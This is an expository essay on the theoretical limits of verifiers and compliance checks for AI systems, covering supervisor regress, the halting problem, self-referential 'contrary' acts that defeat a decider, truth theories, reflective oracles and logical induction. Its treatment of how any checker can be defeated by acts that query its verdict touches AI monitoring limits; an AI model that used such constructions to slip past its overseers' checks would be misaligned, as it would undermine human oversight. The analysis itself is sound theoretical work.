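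Developers might instead have a second AI system check the first, a third check the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a final guarantee, because a supervisor able to check a fully general AI system must itself be one, and so needs checking too. However many levels there are, nobody has certified the top one. This regress is his version of the old question "who verifies the verifier?", and it arises because each system needs a separate judge, not because any system judges itself.

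His proof assumes that every supervisor can run any program and also rewrites itself. He defends the first assumption by arguing that a weaker supervisor would have blind spots, but this gives no reason for a supervisor to rewrite itself. A proof checker, for instance, can check proofs about very complicated programs without changing its own code. People can examine the checker once and then leave it unchanged, just as a firm can approve its checking routine in advance. Ending the regress this way gives up completeness, because the checker will refuse safe programs that arrive without a proof.

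The argument about blind spots is sound for a verifier that only tests a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a program that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, so an honest verifier approves it. A verifier that reads the code can sometimes determine what a program will do on infinitely many inputs, for example when a few lines show that it ignores its input and always prints 0.

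### From all programs to one program

These theorems show that every decider fails on some program, but people often care about a single program, such as the software the engineer delivered this morning. A single yes-or-no question about one program can't be undecidable in the sense used here, because undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions that one procedure must answer. Consider two useless deciders, one that calls every program safe and one that calls every program malicious. One of them is right about her software, though this doesn't help the robot find out which.

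A particular program can still be very hard to verify. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths, and these can include the fact that a certain program is safe. Another system, with stronger assumptions, may prove it. The general theorem doesn't determine whether the engineer's software is of this kind or is twenty lines that a student can easily verify.

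Englert and colleagues caution that it is difficult even to define what it would mean for hard cases to be rare, because there are infinitely many programs and the share that counts as hard depends on how people encode them. Their theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not support claims that robots will usually fail or that they will almost never fail.

A general-purpose AI agent complicates the distinction because it is a single program that can run any code its users supply. Users can make infinitely many requests, and no algorithm can correctly predict what the agent will do with every one. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) infer from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

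If an agent can run any program, the theorems imply that any given predictor will fail on some questions about the agent's behaviour, but its behaviour on ordinary requests may still be predictable. Python can express every computable procedure, yet anyone can predict the output of a two-line Python program that prints itself. To find out how an AI model will respond to a customer's question about a refund, researchers have to study that particular model. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar conclusion despite his paper's title. He regards it as an empirical question whether any deployed system goes wrong in the way his theorems allow.

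The halting problem does not support the bolder inference that machines cannot reason morally at all. The argument is that a machine cannot know whether its deliberation will ever end, so a military drone might still be deliberating when it has to decide whether to fire. But this applies a result about all possible computations to the drone's own, which its designers chose. They can give it a procedure that provably finishes, or a deadline and a rule to hold fire when time runs out. The drone may still decide badly, but that is an objection to its moral judgment and is unrelated to halting. Good deliberation also does not require knowing in advance when it will end, since a jury can reach the right verdict without having known whether it would take an hour or a week.

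The halting problem also doesn't distinguish machines from people without a further premise about human minds. It limits any judge whose verdicts a program could reproduce, and that includes people if a program could reproduce human moral judgment. The claim that no program could do so needs a separate argument. Englert and colleagues avoid this dispute by making no claim about a human guard deciding whether to release the engineer.

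They do worry that a government whose autonomous weapon had committed a war crime could misuse their theorem by describing the crime as a provably unavoidable error. This would be a bad excuse, because the theorem shows only that each decider must fail somewhere. It doesn't show that this weapon had to fail in this case, and a different program might have judged the case correctly.

### Undecidable problems and expensive ones

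Even when a verifier could decide a question in principle, the computation may take too long. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. A program could work backwards from the finished games to find the best move in every position, but no computer could complete the search. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable, whereas an undecidable problem is one that no program can solve in every case, even with unlimited time.

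Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check quickly becomes intractable as inputs grow, even though the problem is decidable. At a million inputs per second, checking a network with a 40-bit input would take about 13 days. With an 80-bit input, which is far shorter than the inputs to modern AI models, it would take about 38 billion years. Doubling the computer's speed would allow only one more input bit in the same time.

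Intractable problems often become manageable when people exploit their structure. Many neural networks divide their possible inputs into regions and behave as a linear function within each one. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a verifier check these regions instead of individual inputs. One calculation can then cover an enormous number of inputs, though there may still be too many regions to check. A faster computer or a shorter input may also make an intractable check feasible.

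None of this gives a total and correct decider for the engineer's software as long as she may deliver any linear-time program with inputs of any length. Such a decider requires restricting the programs or their inputs. Gumbau Mezquita shows that even a verifier restricted to one finite system may face a PSPACE-hard problem, meaning one at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for the worst cases of such problems, though nobody has proved this. He points out that this result also concerns the worst cases, and that many individual specifications are much easier to check.

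## Withholding a verdict, repeating it, or judging from a higher level

Some acts can query the verdict on themselves and respond to it. According to Sifnaios, a decider that judges such acts can have any two of three properties, but not all three. It can be definite, meaning that it answers every question with a yes or a no. It can be correct. It can also stay at the level it judges, meaning that it is a program of the same kind as the acts, so they can consult it. Abstaining gives up definiteness, and judging with more power than any of the acts have gives up the shared level. A designer who keeps both of those properties has to accept some wrong answers. Repeating the verdict until it settles does not avoid this trade-off, because for some acts it never settles.

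Sifnaios does not claim that the preprint's individual proofs are difficult, and presents the exact location of the boundary as its contribution. In the preprint's vocabulary, an item "manifests" if its program stops and outputs 1, which corresponds to being admissible. "Annul" means refuse, and "exempt" means approve. A "sound" decider in the preprint is one that never refuses an admissible act, whereas soundness in this report means never approving an inadmissible one.

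### Answering "undecided"

Suppose the moral arbitrator gets a third button, an amber one for "undecided". The contrarian still does something immoral if he sees green and does nothing otherwise, so green and red are both wrong. If the arbitrator presses amber, the contrarian does nothing, which is moral. The arbitrator is therefore still sound, because he has approved nothing immoral, but he is incomplete, because he has failed to approve a moral act.

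The contrarian cannot make amber false because amber is not a claim about his act. He can only make it less useful, by misbehaving on amber as well as on green. His act is then immoral, and the arbitrator has failed to condemn it but has not approved it either.

Anyone who sees the amber light, including the arbitrator, can work out that the original contrarian will do nothing. The arbitrator can safely tell a colleague this, but he cannot change his verdict to green while the contrarian is still watching, because the contrarian would respond to the change.

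A programmer can always improve an abstaining decider by patching it. The contrary program runs its own copy of the decider, gets "undecided" from it, and does no harm, so the programmer can add a line to the decider that approves this program. The approval is correct because the program still uses the old copy. But the patched decider has a contrary program of its own, which needs another patch. Sifnaios notes a similar result for refusals, that any program listing only inadmissible acts omits at least one, and that a second program can compute an omitted act from the first one's text.

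Sifnaios uses a standard result to show that an abstaining decider must withhold its verdict on some programs that finish normally, not only on programs that never finish. Suppose a decider only has to distinguish programs that output 1 from programs that output 0, and any answer will do for the rest. If it always answers yes or no, it still gives the wrong answer for the usual contrary program, which outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. That program finishes because the decider always answers.

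### Sentences without a truth value

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) developed a way of withholding a verdict on sentences. He imagines teaching the word "true" to someone who may call a sentence true exactly when she is willing to assert it. At first she can judge only sentences that do not contain the word, such as "Snow is white." She can then accept "'Snow is white' is true." If she knows that a newspaper printed "Snow is white", she can also accept "Some sentence in that newspaper is true", and then judge sentences about that claim.

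Each stage assigns truth values to more sentences and never reverses an earlier result, until eventually a stage adds nothing new. Kripke calls this a fixed point, because applying the rule again changes no truth value and fills no gap. He calls the sentences that have a truth value by then "grounded".

In Kripke's process, neither the liar sentence nor the truth-teller, "This sentence is true," receives a truth value if the process starts without assumptions. If it starts by assuming that the truth-teller is true, or that it is false, it still reaches a fixed point, and the truth-teller keeps the assumed value there. The liar has no truth value in any fixed point, which is how Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence. The message "The compliance check approved this message" behaves like the truth-teller, while "The compliance check refused this message" behaves like the liar.

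Kripke doubts that anyone could filter out paradoxical sentences in advance, because the facts can make an ordinary remark paradoxical, as in his example of Nixon and Jones. A decider that abstained on every act that mentions a verdict would be using such a filter and would withhold approval from many harmless acts.

Truth-value gaps also invite an objection. If the liar sentence has no truth value, then it is not true, which is what it states. Gaifman (1992) calls this the strong liar. For him, the puzzle is that we seem unable to express the true conclusion that the sentence is not true without repeating that sentence or an equivalent one.

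Kripke accepts that although his process never makes the liar true, nobody can state this in the language he constructs, because the language's rules allow "the liar is not true" only if the liar is false. Describing the process requires a richer language. Kripke also considers a repair that makes the word "true" false of every sentence the process has not made true. Speakers can then correctly assert that the liar is not true. But that assertion is the liar sentence, so their own word "true" does not apply to it. Expressing the full concept of truth for the repaired language again requires a richer one.

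A decider that prints "undecided" faces a harder version of this problem. Kripke treats a gap as the absence of a value, not a third value. His process never reverses a result because no sentence can become true through another sentence's lack of a value. But a program can contain the instruction "if the verdict is 'undecided', do nothing", which makes its behaviour depend on such a lack. When the arbitrator presses amber, the true conclusion "this act is moral" is as hard for him to announce as Gaifman's conclusion about the liar.

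### Judging from above

The logician Alfred Tarski avoided the liar paradox by using a hierarchy of languages. The lowest language has no word for the truth of its own sentences. Each higher language has a word for truth that applies only to sentences in the language below it, so no sentence in the hierarchy can deny its own truth.

Kripke objects that speakers often cannot know which level they need. Suppose Dean, a White House lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each intends to include the other's assertion, but in a fixed hierarchy at most one can succeed. Yet both assertions may have obvious truth values. If Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's assertion is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's assertion is true. Similarly, if a firm arranged its auditing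 agents in a strict hierarchy, no two agents could audit each other's reports, even when the reports were harmless.

Sifnaios measures how far a correct decider must be above the acts it judges, in units called Turing jumps. No ordinary program can correctly determine, for every ordinary program, whether it will stop, so a device that could do this would be one jump above ordinary programs. Programs that can use the device can answer any halting question about ordinary programs. But none of them can answer every halting question about programs of their own kind, since such a program could check its own case and then do the opposite of the answer. Answering those questions takes a second device, one jump higher, and the sequence continues without end.

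A correct decider that always answers needs exactly one jump more power than the programs it judges, which is the power of the halting device. It needs at least that much because any program can be rewritten to output 1 if the original stops, and the decider's verdict on the new program reveals whether the original stops. One jump is enough because any program can also be rewritten to run forever unless the original outputs 1, and the halting device's answer about the new program is the correct verdict on the original.

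Engineers cannot build a device that decides whether any given program halts. A larger computer does not help, because a program can include a copy of any checking software that runs on it and do the opposite of what that software predicts. Engineers can build a higher-level judge only for a restricted set of acts, such as those written in a language that cannot query the decider.

### A constitution that amends itself

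The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found a similar difficulty in constitutional law. He argued in 1969 that nobody can use a constitution's amendment clause to change the clause itself. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, simplifies the argument. Suppose a clause makes an amendment valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it within seven years. The states follow this procedure to adopt a new clause with an incompatible condition. Ross treats the adoption as a deduction:

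1. An amendment is valid if and only if it meets the old condition.
2. The new clause has met the old condition.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if it meets the new condition.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. This cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises, so Ross concludes that the old clause cannot authorise the new one.

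An obvious reply is that the two clauses apply at different times. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (Ratti 2019) discusses the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's version, in which "the constitution" refers to one set of rules in the premise and a later set in the conclusion, so the two do not conflict. Ratti objects that this assumes the new clause replaces the old one instead of joining it, which follows only if the new clause expressly repeals the old one or the legal system has a rule that later law prevails. Drafters can easily meet this condition. Suber's more basic objection is that the new clause gets its authority from the old one through the deduction, and assigning the clauses to different periods does not make an invalid deduction valid.

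Ross also held that self-reference is meaningless. To learn what "this statement" refers to in "This statement is false", a reader has to substitute the whole sentence, which contains "this statement" again. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed. According to Suber, Hart argued that a clause forbidding changes to its own section, itself included, is meaningful because it also refers to other things. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) reports that Hart maintained that rules of change can provide for their own amendment. In his general theory of law, though, a new ultimate rule is valid if it gains acceptance, whether or not the old rule could formally produce it.

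On Ratti's account, Ross resolved the puzzle by moving up a level, to a basic norm outside the written law under which people identify valid law by each successive amendment rule. Legal practice suggests that people can amend an amendment clause without first resolving the puzzle. Suber counts 47 American states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. He still considers the paradox real, but concludes that law can tolerate it because law is whatever people accept as law.

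The time-based reply looks stronger if the amendment is seen as a procedure. The states finish ratifying before the new clause takes effect, and the clause does not undo their votes. Similarly, a firm's existing check can approve a replacement, which the firm then installs. A contradiction would require a clause that applies retroactively. Suppose three-quarters of the states adopt a clause that invalidates every amendment passed without unanimous support, including this one. If the clause is valid, it was never validly adopted. If it is invalid, the old rule still governs, and the states adopted the clause correctly under that rule.

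### Repeating the verdict

A decider could give a provisional verdict, work out what the act would do in response, and judge again. Sifnaios studies this procedure by adding a symbol, ASK, to a language whose programs a decider could otherwise judge correctly. When a program reaches ASK, it receives the decider's verdict on that same program. The contrary act then only has to evaluate ASK and output 1 after a refusal or 0 after an approval. Moser and colleagues needed a different contrary candidate for each certifier, but with ASK the same program text defeats every decider, because ASK returns the verdict of whichever decider is in use.

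The repeated procedure starts by approving everything. In each later round, the decider judges every act again and answers each ASK with the verdict from the previous round. Every round finishes because the decider doesn't simulate itself, which would lead to endless nesting. Ten rounds take ten evaluations of each act.

If an act queries only the verdict on itself, its next verdict can depend on its last one in just four ways. Messages to the firm's regulator, which are admissible if they are true, provide an example of each:

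| Next verdict | Message | Verdicts from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | "Seven is a prime number." | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Always no | "Eight is a prime number." | yes, no, no, no |
| Copy the last one | "The check approved this message." | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Negate the last one | "The check refused this message." | yes, no, yes, no |

Only the negating message keeps the verdict changing. The verdict on the copying message settles on "yes" only because the procedure began by approving everything, and it would have settled on "no" if the procedure had begun by refusing everything. For the negating message, stopping after ten rounds gives one verdict and stopping after eleven gives the other, so a limit on rounds guarantees a definite verdict but not a correct one. Sifnaios observes that the long-run share of approvals for this message, one half, is also the probability a reflective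 oracle must use in such a case.

### Acts that query each other

Longer cycles require acts that refer to the verdicts on one another. Suppose message A is "The check refused message B", and message B is "The check approved message A." If A and B also stand for the current verdicts on these messages, and A′ and B′ for the next round's verdicts, the rules are A′ = not B and B′ = A.

| Round | A | B |
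|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes |

The verdicts pass through every possible combination and return to their starting point after four rounds. None of the combinations is right, because B's verdict would have to match A's and A's would have to be the opposite of B's.

Verdicts may also cycle when a correct combination exists. Suppose two messages, A and B, each report that the check refused the other. Approving one and refusing the other would be correct. But a decider that starts by approving both and updates both verdicts simultaneously will alternate forever between refusing both and approving both. If it judged A first and used the new verdict when judging B, it would refuse A, approve B and stay there. An oscillating verdict is therefore a reliable sign of a contrary act only if the act queries only the verdict on itself,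 the case for which Sifnaios proves the connection.

With n acts, there are 2ⁿ combinations of verdicts, so the sequence must begin to repeat within 2ⁿ rounds. For 20 acts, that limit is more than a million rounds. Sifnaios shows that, for infinitely many values of n, some list of n acts has a cycle of 2ⁿ − 1 rounds.

Sifnaios also proves that determining whether a given act's verdict ever settles is PSPACE-complete, provided that the input lists all the acts involved. The problem is therefore PSPACE-hard, but a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially. The decider needs little memory because it stores only the current verdicts and a counter. It runs 2ⁿ rounds, notes the verdict, then runs another 2ⁿ rounds and checks whether the verdict ever changes. The difficulty is the time this takes. To prove hardness, Sifnaios uses the verdicts on a list of acts to simulate a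 computer's memory, and adds one act whose verdict flips every round until the computer accepts its input. Predicting whether the flipping stops is then as hard as predicting whether the computer accepts. This is a worst-case result, and a short list like the pair of messages takes only a few steps to check.

Philosophers had already studied the same procedure as a theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) credits the idea to Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta, who developed it independently. It treats a 1993 book by Gupta and Nuel Belnap as the standard account. The procedure starts with a hypothesis about which sentences are true, uses it to evaluate every sentence, and adopts the results as the next hypothesis. The liar sentence switches between true and false at every revision. Gupta and Belnap do not try to prevent this, because they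 want to describe how people actually reason about truth, including where that reasoning is unstable.

They are stricter than Sifnaios about what counts as settled. They count a sentence as "categorically" true, or true without qualification, only if it becomes stably true from every starting hypothesis. The truth-teller fails this test because it keeps whatever value it starts with. A decider could use the same test by running the rounds from every possible set of initial verdicts and abstaining if the results differ, though n acts have 2ⁿ such sets.

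Revision can also settle sentences that Kripke's process leaves without a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three sentences:

- P: "Q is true or R is true."
- Q: "P is true."
- R: "P is not true."

Since P is either true or not, one of Q and R must be true, which makes P true. Q is then true and R is not. Revision reaches this result within three rounds from any starting hypothesis. Kripke's process gives none of the three sentences a value, because each needs another to have one first.

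No finite number of rounds of revision can settle some sentences. An example uses an endless series that begins with a logical truth, and in which each later sentence states that the one before it is true. If the first hypothesis makes them all false, each revision makes one more of them true. Every sentence in the series eventually becomes true, but "Every sentence in the series is true" is still false after any finite number of revisions. Gupta and Belnap therefore continue the process beyond all the finite stages. A program cannot complete infinitely many rounds and then begin another, so a decider that started by refusing the whole series would forever refuse the claim that every sentence in it is true.

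## Verdicts given as probabilities

Either verdict, approval or refusal, is wrong for the message "The compliance check refused this message", but a probability can be right. Suppose the check approves the message with probability x and also gives x as the probability that the message is true. The message is true exactly when the check refuses it, which happens with probability 1 − x. The stated probability is therefore right when x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2.

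The same approach works for many other acts. Let f(x) be the probability that an act is admissible when the check approves it with probability x. If f is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal at a fixed point, where f(x) = x.

Let x be the probability a procedure gives that an act is admissible, and f(x) the actual probability given that verdict. If f has a jump, there may be no x for which f(x) = x. For example, suppose an act is admissible if x is below 1/2 and inadmissible if x is 1/2 or more. Then f(x) is 1 for every x below 1/2 and 0 for every other x, so it never equals x. Probabilities therefore don't help when an act's admissibility depends on the exact value of x and switches at a sharp threshold. They do help when it depends only on the result of a coin toss with bias x.

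### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe a device that hides its exact probabilities in this way. Their machines are ordinary programs with two extra instructions, one that tosses a coin with any rational bias and one that consults an oracle O. A query O(M, p) asks whether machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may consult the same oracle while it runs, even about itself. For machines that are certain to stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

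- If Pr(M outputs 1) > p, then O(M, p) returns 1 with certainty.
- If Pr(M outputs 1) < p, then O(M, p) returns 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or choose at random with any bias. Each call is independent, so two calls with the same borderline query may get different answers.

The liar machine asks the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer:

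```
M:  output 1 − O(M, 0.5)
```

Let q be the probability that O(M, 0.5) returns 1. M outputs 1 when the oracle returns 0, so Pr(M outputs 1) = 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the first condition would make q equal to 1, and 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the second condition would make q equal to 0, and 1 − q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q = 1/2. The oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M outputs 1 half the time.

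The bias depends on the threshold in the query. If the machine outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3) instead, the same argument gives 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.7. This complicates Sifnaios's reading of the liar machine's 1/2 as the average of a verdict that alternates between yes and no. With a threshold of 0.3, the verdict would still alternate and average 1/2 rather than 0.7.

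For some machines, the conditions allow several answers. A machine that outputs O(M, 0.5) unchanged, for example, resembles the message that reports its own approval, and q can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Two reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about this machine, and each can be correct about how the machine behaves when it uses that oracle.

### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can satisfy the conditions for all machines at once. Solving for q one machine at a time doesn't establish this, because machines can query the oracle about one another in endless combinations. The proof begins with an arbitrary guess consisting of two infinite lists. One gives the probability that the oracle returns 1 for each query, and the other gives the probability that each machine outputs 1.

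They then state which revisions of a guess are permissible. If the guess puts a machine's probability above p, the revised oracle must return 1 to the query with threshold p, and if the guess puts it below p, the revised oracle must return 0. If the two are equal, the revised oracle may return 1 with any probability. The revised probability for a machine depends on its first step. If that step is a coin toss, the revised probability is the average of the guessed probabilities for the two machines that could result, weighted by the coin's bias. If it is an oracle call, the weights are the guessed probabilities of the two answers.

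A guess describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permissible revisions. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such guess exists. The theorem allows a rule to permit a range of results, provided that each range has no gaps and that the limit of a series of permissible revisions is itself permissible. Letting the oracle randomize at the threshold meets these requirements because every probability from 0 to 1 is then permissible there, instead of the permitted value jumping from 0 to 1.

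The proof gives no method for finding the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) provides one that works only in the limit. Its program lists all queries and builds partial oracles, which answer the first k queries with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines for k steps and discards any partial oracle that already violates the conditions. It then tries to extend the rest to k + 1 queries, backtracking when it reaches a dead end. The program's answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell in general when an answer is close enough to rely on.

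No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to a known accuracy. If a program could compute them to within 1/3, a machine T could use it to estimate the probability that O(T, 0.5) returns 1, then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T tosses no coins, so its output is certain, and O(T, 0.5) must return that same output with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 would distinguish a certain 1 from a certain 0, so T would always output the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. The liar machine avoids this contradiction because it receives only the result of a coin toss, not the probability behind it.

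A reflective oracle is still weaker than a device that solves the halting problem. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. Leike and colleagues require the oracle to return 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but allow either answer in between. The oracle can therefore treat the missing 0.2 as if the machine had produced some output, without revealing that the machine sometimes runs forever. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

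*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the oracle must switch from 1 to 0 at a single point in that range. A machine can then find this point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and so estimate, to any desired accuracy, the probabilities that the oracle assigns to any machine's outputs. The paper also extends the construction to machines with more than two possible outputs, and shows that some of these oracles are computable in the limit as well.

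This doesn't conflict with the proof by Moser and colleagues that no randomized certifier can keep its chance of error at or below 1/3 in every case. A reflective oracle isn't a program, and its error isn't guaranteed to be low in borderline cases. Someone who used O(M, 0.5) to predict the next output of the liar machine would be wrong half the time.

An error bound would destroy the oracle's protection. If the oracle returned one particular answer with probability 2/3, a machine could ask the same question 101 times, identify that answer from the majority more than 99.9% of the time, and then do the opposite. But the majority of 101 fair coin tosses is as unpredictable as a single toss, so repeating the question doesn't help the machine predict an oracle that gives each answer with probability 1/2.

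### A language that contains its own probabilities

Logicians face a similar problem with sentences. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, and Kripke's alternative leaves some sentences without a truth value. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed giving each sentence a probability instead. They developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's notice *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes one of their objections to truth-value gaps, which is that nothing limits how many sentences are left undefined.

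Their language has a symbol P for the probabilities that the system itself assigns. These probabilities must be coherent. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* breaks coherence down into three rules: every logical truth has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and the probability of any sentence A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

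It would be natural to add that the system knows its own probabilities exactly. Coherence makes this impossible, as the following sentence shows:

G: "P(G) is less than 1/2."

If P(G) were 0.2 and the system knew this, it would be certain that G is true, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.8, or even exactly 1/2, and the system knew this, it would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore require slightly less than exact knowledge. Their reflection principle is that, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

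if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The system is certain that its probability for a sentence lies in a given interval whenever that probability is strictly inside the interval. This still rules out 0.2 and 0.8 for G, because an interval such as 0.1 to 0.3 lies entirely on one side of 1/2. But every interval around 1/2 contains values on both sides. The system can therefore be certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any closer limits around 1/2, and still give probability 1/2 to G, the claim that P(G) is below 1/2.

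The logic permits this, even though 1/2 is the only real number inside all of these intervals, because it doesn't exclude values of P(G) that differ from 1/2 by less than every positive fraction. As with the oracle, a fixed point exists because the system cannot know for certain which side of the threshold its probability is on.

The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem and provides no way to compute the probabilities. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* reports a further limit, given in its title. The inner principle is a version of the reflection principle stated within the system. A system can therefore obey the reflection principle yet be unable to assign positive probability to both its own coherence and the inner principle together. The post leaves open whether a weaker inner principle might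 work.

### A market in mathematical claims

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method that a computer can in principle carry out. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities over time. Ordinary probability theory offers little help with this task because it requires a coherent reasoner to give every logical truth probability 1 from the start, including those that would take a century to prove.

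The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 corresponds to a probability of 70%. Each day, a theorem prover adds finitely many sentences to its list of proved results, the market publishes prices, and traders buy or sell. A trader is a program that calculates its orders in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit.

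*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a market as satisfying the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it. The paper proves that, for any theorem prover of this kind, a program can compute prices that satisfy the criterion.

The market also has to price sentences about its own prices. For each day n, let Gₙ be the sentence "The price of Gₙ on day n is less than $0.50." If the price were $0.40 or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on each of those days. Those sentences would be true, so every share would eventually pay $1 and earn the trader at least $0.60. If the price were $0.60 or more on infinitely many days, those sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling shares that never pay anything. Either strategy would exploit the market, so the price must eventually stay between $0.40 and $0.60.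 The same reasoning applies to any narrower range around $0.50, so the price converges to $0.50.

Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Without this rule, a trader might be able to exploit the market by buying a full share at every price below $0.50, since Gₙ is true at $0.4999 and a share would still earn about $0.50. Under the rule, a trader that buys one share at $0.49 and none at $0.50 must gradually reduce its order between these prices. The market can then set the price so close to $0.50 that the trader buys almost nothing and its total profit stays limited.

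The same requirement, that orders change continuously with prices, makes it possible to compute the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the traders' combined orders cannot make a profit, and a program can search for rational numbers close enough to them. This search is far too slow for practical use. The convergence theorem also doesn't specify a day by which the price of Gₙ must be close to $0.50.

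Each Gₙ also has a definite truth value. If the published price is $0.4999, anyone who reads it knows that Gₙ is true and that a price of $1 would have been more accurate. But if the published price had been $1, Gₙ would have been false.

### When accuracy conflicts with coherence

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a rational person faced with such a proposition should have incoherent credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1). Let S be the proposition "My credence in S is less than 1/2." Coherence requires the person's credences in S and not-S to add up to 1.

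A standard measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. The table shows the total inaccuracy of the person's credences in S and not-S, where the credence in S determines whether S is true.

| Credence in S | Credence in not-S | S is then | Total inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | True | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
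| 0.4 | 0 | True | 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The last row is the best possible result. A credence in S below 1/2 makes S true, so its squared error exceeds 0.25. A credence of 1/2 or more makes S false, so its squared error is at least 0.25. The person does best with credence 1/2 in S and 1 in not-S, which add up to 1.5. The best coherent pair, 1/2 and 1/2, is twice as inaccurate.

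One reply is that this calculation favors changing the facts to suit one's beliefs, whereas beliefs should fit the facts as they are. If we hold the truth value of S fixed, the coherent pair 0.25 and 0.75 is more accurate than Caie's pair whether S is true or false. If S is true, the coherent pair has an inaccuracy of 1.125 and Caie's pair has 1.25. If S is false, the coherent pair has 0.125 and Caie's pair has 0.25.

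Nobody can choose a credence of 0.25 in S and keep its truth value fixed, because having that credence makes S true. The person's inaccuracy is then 1.125, much worse than Caie's 0.25. The dispute therefore depends on whether accuracy is a result to bring about or a standard for judging how well beliefs fit a given world. A strong argument for the second view is that the first would recommend believing something absurd whenever that belief would make enough of the person's other beliefs true.

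The reply defends coherence, but it doesn't provide a credence that a person with perfect self-knowledge could keep. Someone who knows that their credence in S is exactly 1/2 can infer that S is false, just as the system could with G. *How to express self-referential probability* proposes a different restriction on self-knowledge, using a construction like Kripke's. The principle that people are certain of their own credences then applies only where the claim about a credence is true in that construction. Such a claim can also lack a truth value, in which case the principle doesn't apply.

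### What to do at one half

An agent usually has to act, and a probability alone does not determine an action. Fallenstein and colleagues show how an agent with two options can use a reflective oracle to choose. Let u₀ and u₁ be the values of options 0 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle about a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and takes option 1 if O(E, 0.5) returns 1. In their example, option 0 pays $20 and option 1 pays $15. If these have values 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

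The oracle can answer this query at random only if E outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. In that case the options are equally good in expectation, so the agent loses nothing by choosing at random. When two agents try to outguess each other, this randomness also produces the mixed strategies of game theory.

A probability of 1/2 that an act is admissible is different, because one of the two possible mistakes may cost much more than the other. Suppose that sending a false message to the regulator costs the firm 10 units and withholding a true one costs 1. The draft reads "The compliance check refused this message", and the agent sends it only if the check approves it. Approving the message makes it false and costs 10, while refusing it makes it true and costs 1. Deciding by a fair coin toss costs 5.5 on average, so the firm should always refuse the message, even though this means withholding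 a true statement. The coin toss would make the stated probability correct, but either result would still be a mistake.

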